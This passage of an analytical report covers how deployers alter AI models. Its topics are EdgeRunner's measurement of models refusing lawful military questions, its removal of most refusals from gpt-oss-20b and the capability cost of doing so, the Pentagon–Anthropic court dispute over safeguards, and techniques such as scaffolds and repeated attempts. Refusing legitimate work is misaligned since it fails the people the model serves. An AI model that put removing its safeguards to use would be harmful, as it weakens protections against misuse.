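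OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of AI users. In SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, the company's chief operating officer put its traffic at roughly 1 per cent of the world's total. Its data leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly or run a model on their own computer, as a player worried about privacy might. One popular app can also shift the figures. Early in 2026 OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* listed Janitor AI, a role-play service, first among the apps that share their usage publicly. And because the study counts tokens rather than people, a few heavy players can account for more of the total than many occasional users. Some of its authors work for OpenRouter and others for the venture capital firm a16z, which had backed the previous company of OpenRouter's founder.

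The 52 per cent figure is also probably out of date. OpenRouter's *Task classification market share* now sorts requests into code, data, agent and general tasks, with no category for role-play. Software agents overtook human users as the main source of traffic on 6 February 2026, according to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026). By October, customer accounts that OpenRouter classes as agentic generated 76 per cent of all tokens, up from 8 per cent a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026).

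Role-play on OpenRouter could have grown several times over even though its share fell. The platform handled 790 trillion tokens in October, nearly 25 times as many as in January. The 24 per cent that didn't come from agentic accounts was about 190 trillion tokens, roughly six times the platform's entire traffic in January.

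## Defence: the US military and models that refuse

The US military wants AI models that refuse fewer of its requests. It can get them from contractors that modify open-weight models, or by pressing the companies that run hosted models to relax their limits. EdgeRunner AI, a veteran-founded startup, tried the first approach on an OpenAI model. The Pentagon pressed several companies in 2026, and its dispute with Anthropic was still before the courts in late November. "The Pentagon" here means the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

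### Llama and the Chinese army

Military researchers were already adapting open-weight models in 2024. That November, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot from an early version of Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. The researchers did not say whether the army was using it.

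The researchers had broken Llama's licence, which prohibited military use and espionage. Meta called the use unauthorised and dismissed the version as outdated, but it couldn't recall the model. Days later, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Until then, the ban had probably restrained American contractors, who risked legal trouble by breaking it, more than it restrained the Chinese army.

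### EdgeRunner's refusal study

EdgeRunner sells models that run on military laptops with no network connection. In March 2026 its researchers published *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which reports what they believe is the first measurement of how often language models refuse military questions. For the study, US Army veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI, choosing realistic ones that troops would commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The main author of the questions had served 20 years in the special forces.

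The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three of EdgeRunner's own. Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and another model sorted the responses that contained one into outright refusals, deflections (staying vague or changing the subject), and cases where the tested model lacked the knowledge. The researchers counted blank responses separately because these probably came from filters around the model. Everything else counted as an answer, even if it was wrong.

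These are some of the results, including the highest and lowest refusal rates among the public models:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected, blank or lacked knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B, most refusals removed | 69.5% | 29.0% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% | 42.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
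| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

The highest refusal rate, about 98 per cent, has been repeated more widely than the others. It came from one model, on questions chosen because models were likely to refuse them, but Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) reported that well-known models reject military commands about that often. The public model most willing to answer American soldiers' questions came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. All the models in the table date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

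The most informative comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and EdgeRunner 20B. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b as an open-weight model after testing worst-case modifications of the gpt-oss family. EdgeRunner then fine-tuned it on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites to make EdgeRunner 20B. According to *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), the fine-tuned model matched or beat GPT-5, OpenAI's hosted flagship at the time, in all but two settings on four sets of military questions. But it answered the same small number of the veterans' questions as the original. EdgeRunner had made a weak model better at military subjects, much as Bridgewater had made one better at sorting documents, but had not removed OpenAI's limit.

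When the researchers then removed most of the model's refusals, its answer rate rose by 66.5 percentage points and it did about 2 per cent worse on other military tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues consider this a stopgap, because raising the answer rate into the high 90s made the model 10 to 30 per cent worse at its core tasks. They think the lasting solution is to train military models without any examples of refusal.

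Starting from a different model may be an easier option. EdgeRunner Medium, which EdgeRunner built on a model from the French developer Mistral, answered almost two-thirds of the questions. The study gives no score for the original Mistral model, so it's unclear how much of that result came from EdgeRunner's training.

### How often a soldier would meet a refusal

*ARMOR 2025*, a university study by Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), found almost no refusals on military questions. Its 519 multiple-choice questions are based on the US military's law of war manual, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. In one, a unit has found a target, and an attack would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions.

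None of the 21 models that Johns and colleagues tested refused more than 1.7 per cent of their questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 per cent of them and 25.8 per cent of EdgeRunner's, so the difference in refusal rates comes mainly from the questions. EdgeRunner looked for questions that models would refuse, while Johns and colleagues asked about rules rather than methods and checked their questions by hand to avoid violent content that might set off a filter.

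Neither study shows how often models would refuse soldiers' questions in practice, which depends on what soldiers usually ask. If one in a hundred of a unit's questions resembled EdgeRunner's, a model that refused 97 per cent of those and nothing else would refuse about 1 per cent overall. That rate could matter a great deal to a bomb disposal team, though hardly to a clerk.

Models in the university study rarely refused, but the questions they refused were often serious. Some declined questions about when troops may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered their training against violence. Even the best models, which got 95.4 per cent of the questions right, made more errors than any model made refusals. The weakest got 81.1 per cent right.

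### What the armed forces have tried

EdgeRunner has worked with most branches of the US military, but public accounts of this work come largely from the company and contain few results. The Air Force Research Laboratory signed an agreement in December 2024 for EdgeRunner to fine-tune a prototype chatbot. According to The Defense Post's *EdgeRunner AI to Pilot Generative Chatbot on US Air Force's Private Network*, the two planned to test it on the military's internal network for unclassified information. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Selected for Dual CRADAs with U.S. Army and U.S. Air Force* announced further research agreements with Army and Air Force laboratories. The Army agreement covers computer vision and small language models for robots.

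By April 2026 EdgeRunner also had contracts or research agreements with US Special Operations Command and with the school that trains special forces, according to Defense One. It was working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships, and with Lockheed Martin on a new command system for the Army. That month the Space Force hired it for six months to build AI agents for staff who buy equipment. The company's own papers describe fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, although BriefGlance's *Space Force Taps EdgeRunner for Specialized, On-Device Military AI* (2026) describes its models as built "from the ground up".

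The clearest Army project is EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model that EdgeRunner developed with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center and announced in August. EdgeRunner fine-tuned it on Army data and says it makes up to 37 per cent fewer errors on six new Army tests, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*.

These projects show that the armed forces want small models they can run themselves. They don't establish that troops are using the version of EdgeRunner 20B with most of its refusals removed. Much of the work is clerical, and a model that helps fill in procurement forms will rarely have reason to refuse.

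### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon also wants the most capable models, which are mostly hosted. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI agreed to develop military prototypes. In a memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he wanted the newest ones in service within 30 days of public release. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

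Google and xAI accepted the clause and removed some of their models' restrictions, according to Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI accepted it in February for unclassified work but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its usual guardrails. The Pentagon could therefore ask for anything lawful, but the model could still refuse, because lifting a written limit in a contract does not restore an ability suppressed in the model.

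Anthropic refused the clause. Its Claude models were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, where analysts and planners used them for intelligence, operational planning and cyber operations. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive set out two exceptions that the company would not give up, and gave a different reason for each, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

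The first exception was mass surveillance inside the United States. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but argues that the law on domestic surveillance has not caught up with what AI can do. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

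The second exception was fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human involvement. Amodei accepts that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, but considers today's AI systems too unreliable to control them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic enforced both exceptions through its contracts and through safeguards in the models.

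Earlier on 26 February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said the department had no interest in either use. It wanted AI for "all lawful purposes", which he called a "simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from endangering operations and troops, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened that, if it refused, they would cut it off from defence work, declare it a supply-chain risk, and use emergency powers to compel it to drop the safeguards. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as essential.

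Most deployers who dislike a hosted model's limits can only accept them, evade them or stop using the model. The Pentagon could also make refusal expensive for the developer.

### The supply-chain designations in court

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on non-military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

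The government had used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to fight in two courts. They reached opposite results:

| Law behind the designation | Court | Outcome | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court, California | Blocked in March, set aside on 27 August | Not in force |
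| A 2018 law on technology supply chains, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

The California judge called the government's evidence "slim". She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). The Associated Press described the retaliation as punishment for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

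The Washington case depended on the 2018 law's broader definition of supply-chain risk, which includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He also cited a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

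That dispute appears to have concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to the opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a senior Pentagon official had written that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation raised doubts about whether the software might stop working. According to media reports in the case record, Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the Maduro operation. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had said in February that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

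The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. The definition, Katsas wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch" for the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The court replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. Hegseth's own demand for the latest models within 30 days increases the Pentagon's dependence on new versions.

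The D.C. Circuit treated a developer's ability to change a hosted model, usually considered a safety advantage, as evidence of a risk to the customer. A deployer with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't face this risk, which is a large part of EdgeRunner's appeal to the armed forces.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions, because the law's other verbs include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, likewise objects that the ruling widens the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

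Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work.

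### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists OpenAI's three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI also said that it had told the government it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

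The contract nevertheless allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so on a plain reading it could loosen this limit. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes won't affect it. The extract OpenAI published gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons, but not for the policies on when a human must be in control.

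The wording on surveillance is stronger. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had singled out. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not apply to data on Americans that an agency gathers while looking for something else.

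OpenAI relies more on where its models run than on wording. It keeps them on its cloud servers, operates its own filters and involves security-cleared staff. It says it will not supply models with their guardrails off, or put models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone or a laptop. It argues that nobody can use its models to power a fully autonomous weapon without a copy on the device.

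That assurance covers only the models in the agreement. OpenAI had already released gpt-oss-20b for anyone to download, and EdgeRunner built its military version for edge devices. A model of that size may have little use in a weapon, but OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives OpenAI no control over what a contractor does with its own copy.

### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for something closer to what EdgeRunner offers. Its article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, was based on contract documents that the site had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One document provided for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". Another, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated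 that OpenAI had agreed to that version of the contract.

An OpenAI spokesman denied this, saying that the document was an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the contract was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said the contract was not the final version. Neither side has produced the correct document. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

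The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse, and OpenAI's denial confirms this, but they don't show whether OpenAI agreed. It's also unclear what "minimal" would have meant. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that answers lawful military questions but still refuses, for example, to help a user stalk a colleague.

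Most Pentagon staff can now use ChatGPT Mil, which arrived in August on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. It is for unclassified work such as planning and logistics. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they didn't want to use models on that portal for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

### Who should limit lawful military use

One argument for letting the government set the limits is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace the head of an AI company. Another is that commanders need to know before an operation starts that their tools will work. A supplier that interprets its own contract during the operation could put soldiers at risk, whatever its motives. Albergotti adds that AI companies are unlikely to accept responsibility for what happens in battle, so those who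 will be held accountable should decide. Even Khlaaf, who distrusts the Pentagon's request to OpenAI, worries about private companies making wartime decisions that belong to states.

Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that it may choose other suppliers. His argument is about what Anthropic itself should sell. His objection to autonomous weapons resembles an engine maker's refusal to certify an engine for a flight it might not survive, and it should weaken as models become more reliable. His objection to mass surveillance should grow stronger as models improve, because a more capable model would make surveillance more effective. That objection is also harder for the government to accept, because it means a private company is refusing to help with something that Congress has left legal.

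That refusal is easier to defend while the Pentagon has alternatives. If Anthropic declines and OpenAI or Google accepts, the elected government still gets its tools, and no company has vetoed its policy. The government's case would be stronger if only one supplier had an adequate model, or if the armed forces depended on one supplier so heavily that they couldn't switch quickly. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests that its dependence was real but manageable.

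The accountability argument supports the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier. It gives much less support to barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. In the narrower case before it, the D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon didn't have to investigate every use of Claude by every contractor and could cut ties completely instead.

### A refusal in the field

FitzGerald and colleagues consider a refusal in the field a hazard, because soldiers have to understand how terrorists operate to defend against them and may need the answer within minutes. Johns and colleagues agree that refusing a lawful question is a failure, since it leaves someone to make a serious decision without the help they were counting on.

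A refusal tells the soldier that the model has not helped, but a wrong answer about whether an attack is lawful may look just like a right one, and the law of war questions drew far more wrong answers than refusals. Johns and colleagues therefore want models that decline prohibited requests and answer lawful ones, with a separate system to check the answers and pass doubtful cases to a human. FitzGerald and colleagues would also keep many safety behaviours and remove only those that stop troops from carrying out a mission. Both groups want a more selective model, and they differ mainly over how many answers to lawful requests they would give up to get one.

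Refusals are also poorly suited to preventing mass surveillance, one of the uses that worried Anthropic. Surveillance consists of many small requests, such as matching an address to a phone, and a model that handles them one at a time is unlikely to refuse. But a contract can prohibit the whole project, and a developer who monitors a hosted model may notice the pattern across requests.

Refusing to explain how to make explosives can stop a terrorist, but it also stops a bomb disposal officer, and a model can't tell them apart from the words alone. A hosted service could restrict the answer to approved users, but that restriction fails once someone copies the model from an offline laptop.

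## Research automation: tools, repeated attempts and combined models

A research team can often get more from a model without changing its parameters by giving it tools, having it try the same problem many times, or combining it with other models. These methods work on hosted models, and the developer may see only heavy use. Unlike the Pentagon, which wanted models that refuse less, research teams mostly want models that solve harder problems, so their work tends to improve a weak model rather than remove a limit. However, Anthropic does restrict some AI-development work on Claude Fable 5.

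### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements of this kind are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a maths test may mean much more or much less than ten on a general knowledge test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit: the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a developer trains a model with computation C, and someone then improves it. If matching the improved model by training alone would take computation C′, then

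compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

GPT-3.5 running in a scaffold called LATS wrote better programs than GPT-4 did with an ordinary prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train, so the scaffold improved GPT-3.5's results on that test more than a tenfold increase in training computation would have.

They sorted improvements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with its estimated gain on one test or group of tests. Gains varied widely between tests. For data cleaning, the estimated gain was about 5 on general science and engineering tests (the figure in the table) but over 67 on maths tests.

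| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of original training | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Having the model reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which explores many possible actions | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
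| Choosing solutions | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 | about 10% | unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the techniques it reviewed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. They usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, though data cleaning was an expensive exception. GPT-4's training computation cost an estimated 50 million dollars, so 1 per cent would be 500,000 dollars, which many research groups could raise.

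Several of the methods that are cheapest to set up are expensive to run. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold increase in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation when the model is run. A laboratory working on one important problem can afford this more easily than a company answering millions of customers.

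Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also narrow. The model with the calculator and search engine got no better at translation, even though its tools included a translator. The measure does not work when a scaffold makes a new task possible. For example, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it run chemistry experiments, which no amount of extra training would have let the bare model do.

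### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to get more from a model is to ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success and twenty give 88 per cent.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. An open-weight DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs in one attempt. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt succeeded for 56 per cent, while the best system at the time fixed 43 per cent in a single attempt. Running a weak model several times could also be cheaper than running a strong one once. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 per cent for 10.80 dollars in total, while one attempt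 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 per cent for 51 dollars.

The formula predicts much more than this. If every bug had a 15.9 per cent chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58 per cent of them and 250 would have fixed practically all. But the model fixed some bugs easily and had almost no chance with others. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much repeated attempts will help a deployer with a particular problem.

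Repeated attempts can greatly increase a small chance of success. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. But the Pythia models, an older open-weight family, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues suspect is because their training data contained less code. Deliberately leaving a subject out of training could have a similar effect. If a developer has done this thoroughly enough, the chance of success on each attempt may be close to zero, and a deployer would do better to supply the missing knowledge through a tool.

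### Picking out the right answer

Repeated attempts are of little use to someone who can't recognise a right answer, even if twenty attempts have an 88 per cent chance of producing one. In the software experiment, Brown and colleagues used each project's own tests to identify working fixes. In mathematics, a proof checker can identify valid formal proofs.

Ordinary maths problems have no such checker. When Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model 100 attempts at each problem, at least one answer was right for 82.9 per cent of the problems. With 10,000 attempts, this rose to 98.44 per cent. The team also tried choosing a final answer without knowing the solution, either by taking the most common answer or by having another model score the answers. With the better method, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent over the same increase in attempts.

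Software tests are also imperfect checks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written bug fixes, and they would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests.

A small error rate in the checker matters most on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones, and a team keeps generating answers until one passes. If the model is right one time in ten, the accepted answer will be right 69 per cent of the time. If the model is right one time in a hundred, this falls to 17 per cent. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise these percentages, because the ratio of right to wrong answers among those that pass stays the same.

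### Voting

A team without a checker can let several models vote. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second the case where exactly two are. If each model is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than any single model. On open-ended questions, wrong answers may differ from one another while right ones agree, so in a large vote the right answer can win with well under half the votes.

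The formula also holds only if the models' mistakes are independent. If the three 70 per cent models gave identical answers to half the questions and independent answers to the rest, the majority would be right 74.2 per cent of the time, halving the gain from voting. Models trained on much the same internet text probably share many errors. Twenty runs of one model are likely to share even more, which is a reason to combine models from different companies.

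### Sakana's search across several models

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, combined models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in 2025. Its method works on problems where software can score each attempt. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) describe the single-model version in *Wider or Deeper?*. At each step, the program can ask the model for a new answer or have it improve an earlier one. The program estimates a range of likely scores for each option, draws a random score from each range and takes the option with the highest draw. It therefore works mostly on promising answers but still tries uncertain options occasionally. The multi-model version also chooses which model to ask, and learns during the search which one does best on the problem.

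Sakana tested the method on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver sees a few examples of a pattern being transformed and must apply the same rule to a new one. The models wrote each rule as a short program, and the search scored a program by how many of the examples it reproduced. Each puzzle got up to 250 calls to a model. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* gives these results:

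| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini, repeated attempts | 23% |
| o4-mini with Sakana's search | 27.5% |
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with the search | over 30% |
| The same three models, limited to two final answers | 19.2% |

In one puzzle that no single model solved, o4-mini produced a wrong program and the other two models used it to find the right one, which a vote could not have done. But the differences are small in absolute terms. The search solved about five more puzzles than repeated attempts did, and adding two more models solved only a few more.

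The first three results count a puzzle as solved if any of the 250 attempts was right. Under the contest's usual limit of two answers, the three-model system lost more than a third of its successes. The search had found right answers, but its scoring could not distinguish them from wrong ones, because a program can reproduce all the examples and still have the wrong rule.

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models on 16 tests. It estimated that choosing the best model for each question would cut errors by 54 per cent compared with the best single model at the same cost, and that choosing among repeated runs as well would cut them by 82 per cent. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that deployers always know which model to use, when in practice they have to guess.

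### More computation on newer models

Many of these results come from models that are now obsolete. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured whether newer ones still benefit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same simple scaffold. They varied the token budget, the amount of text a model could read and write before it had to stop. The table compares the largest budget typically used in published tests with the much larger one they allowed.

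| Test | Token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

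HealthBench is the clearest failure, since raising the budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect. The two software tests are weaker evidence, because their usual budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and gains there varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the lower figure overstates the models' improvement, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

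Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets. In mathematics, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the later ones were still improving at 10 million tokens. The difference is larger in computer security. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. One reason is that long tasks take more tokens, so a small budget stops the model before it can finish. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a person would also cost more on a longer task, so a larger bill doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less efficient.

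Equal gains still take more and more tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points on its security tasks. If going from 1 million tokens to 2 million adds five points, the next five points take another 2 million tokens and the five after that take another 4 million.

A developer deciding whether a model needs a limit may underestimate its abilities, because a model that handles only two-hour security tasks in the developer's tests might handle fourteen-hour ones for a customer who spends more. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended a "safety buffer", meaning that developers should apply protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, to allow for what others will add after release.

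### Changing only the scaffold

The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds, including a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, with two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither product significantly changed the length of task a model could complete. When METR randomly resampled the data, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7 per cent of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly a tie, while Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent with GPT-5.

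Other comparisons have found large effects. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.7, but by only 6 points with GPT-5.5. Among the three Claude models, the strongest gained the most from structured scaffolds on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds.

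The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those attempts count as wrong answers. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may partly explain its lower score. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, whereas a research team would normally leave it on.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of 18 models. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one designed for the task gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But one such switch on GAIA, the set of questions Starace used, improved some models' results and worsened others'. The researchers also warn that a scaffold designed for a particular test may not work as well elsewhere.

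These findings are compatible because METR compared only competent scaffolds, which already gave the model roughly what it needed and left little to gain. A scaffold that lacks a suitable tool or wastes tokens leaves much more room for improvement. Fixing a poor scaffold is therefore likely to bring a large gain, while the gain from replacing a good one is much less certain. The trading frameworks that Qian and colleagues compared also differed in the information and memory they gave the model, which may explain some of the differences in returns.

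The gains persist on recent models, at least up to those released in the first half of 2026. Extra computation helps most on hard problems with checkable answers, and newer models often make better use of it. Compared with extra computation, the benefit of a new scaffold depends much more on the model, the task and the scaffold it replaces.

### From tools to agents

Some people concerned about AI safety once hoped that developers could avoid the dangers of autonomous systems by building only tools, which give answers and leave people to act on them. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the idea in 2011, compared such a system to Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that this arrangement is unstable because agents, which act on their own, will outcompete tools.

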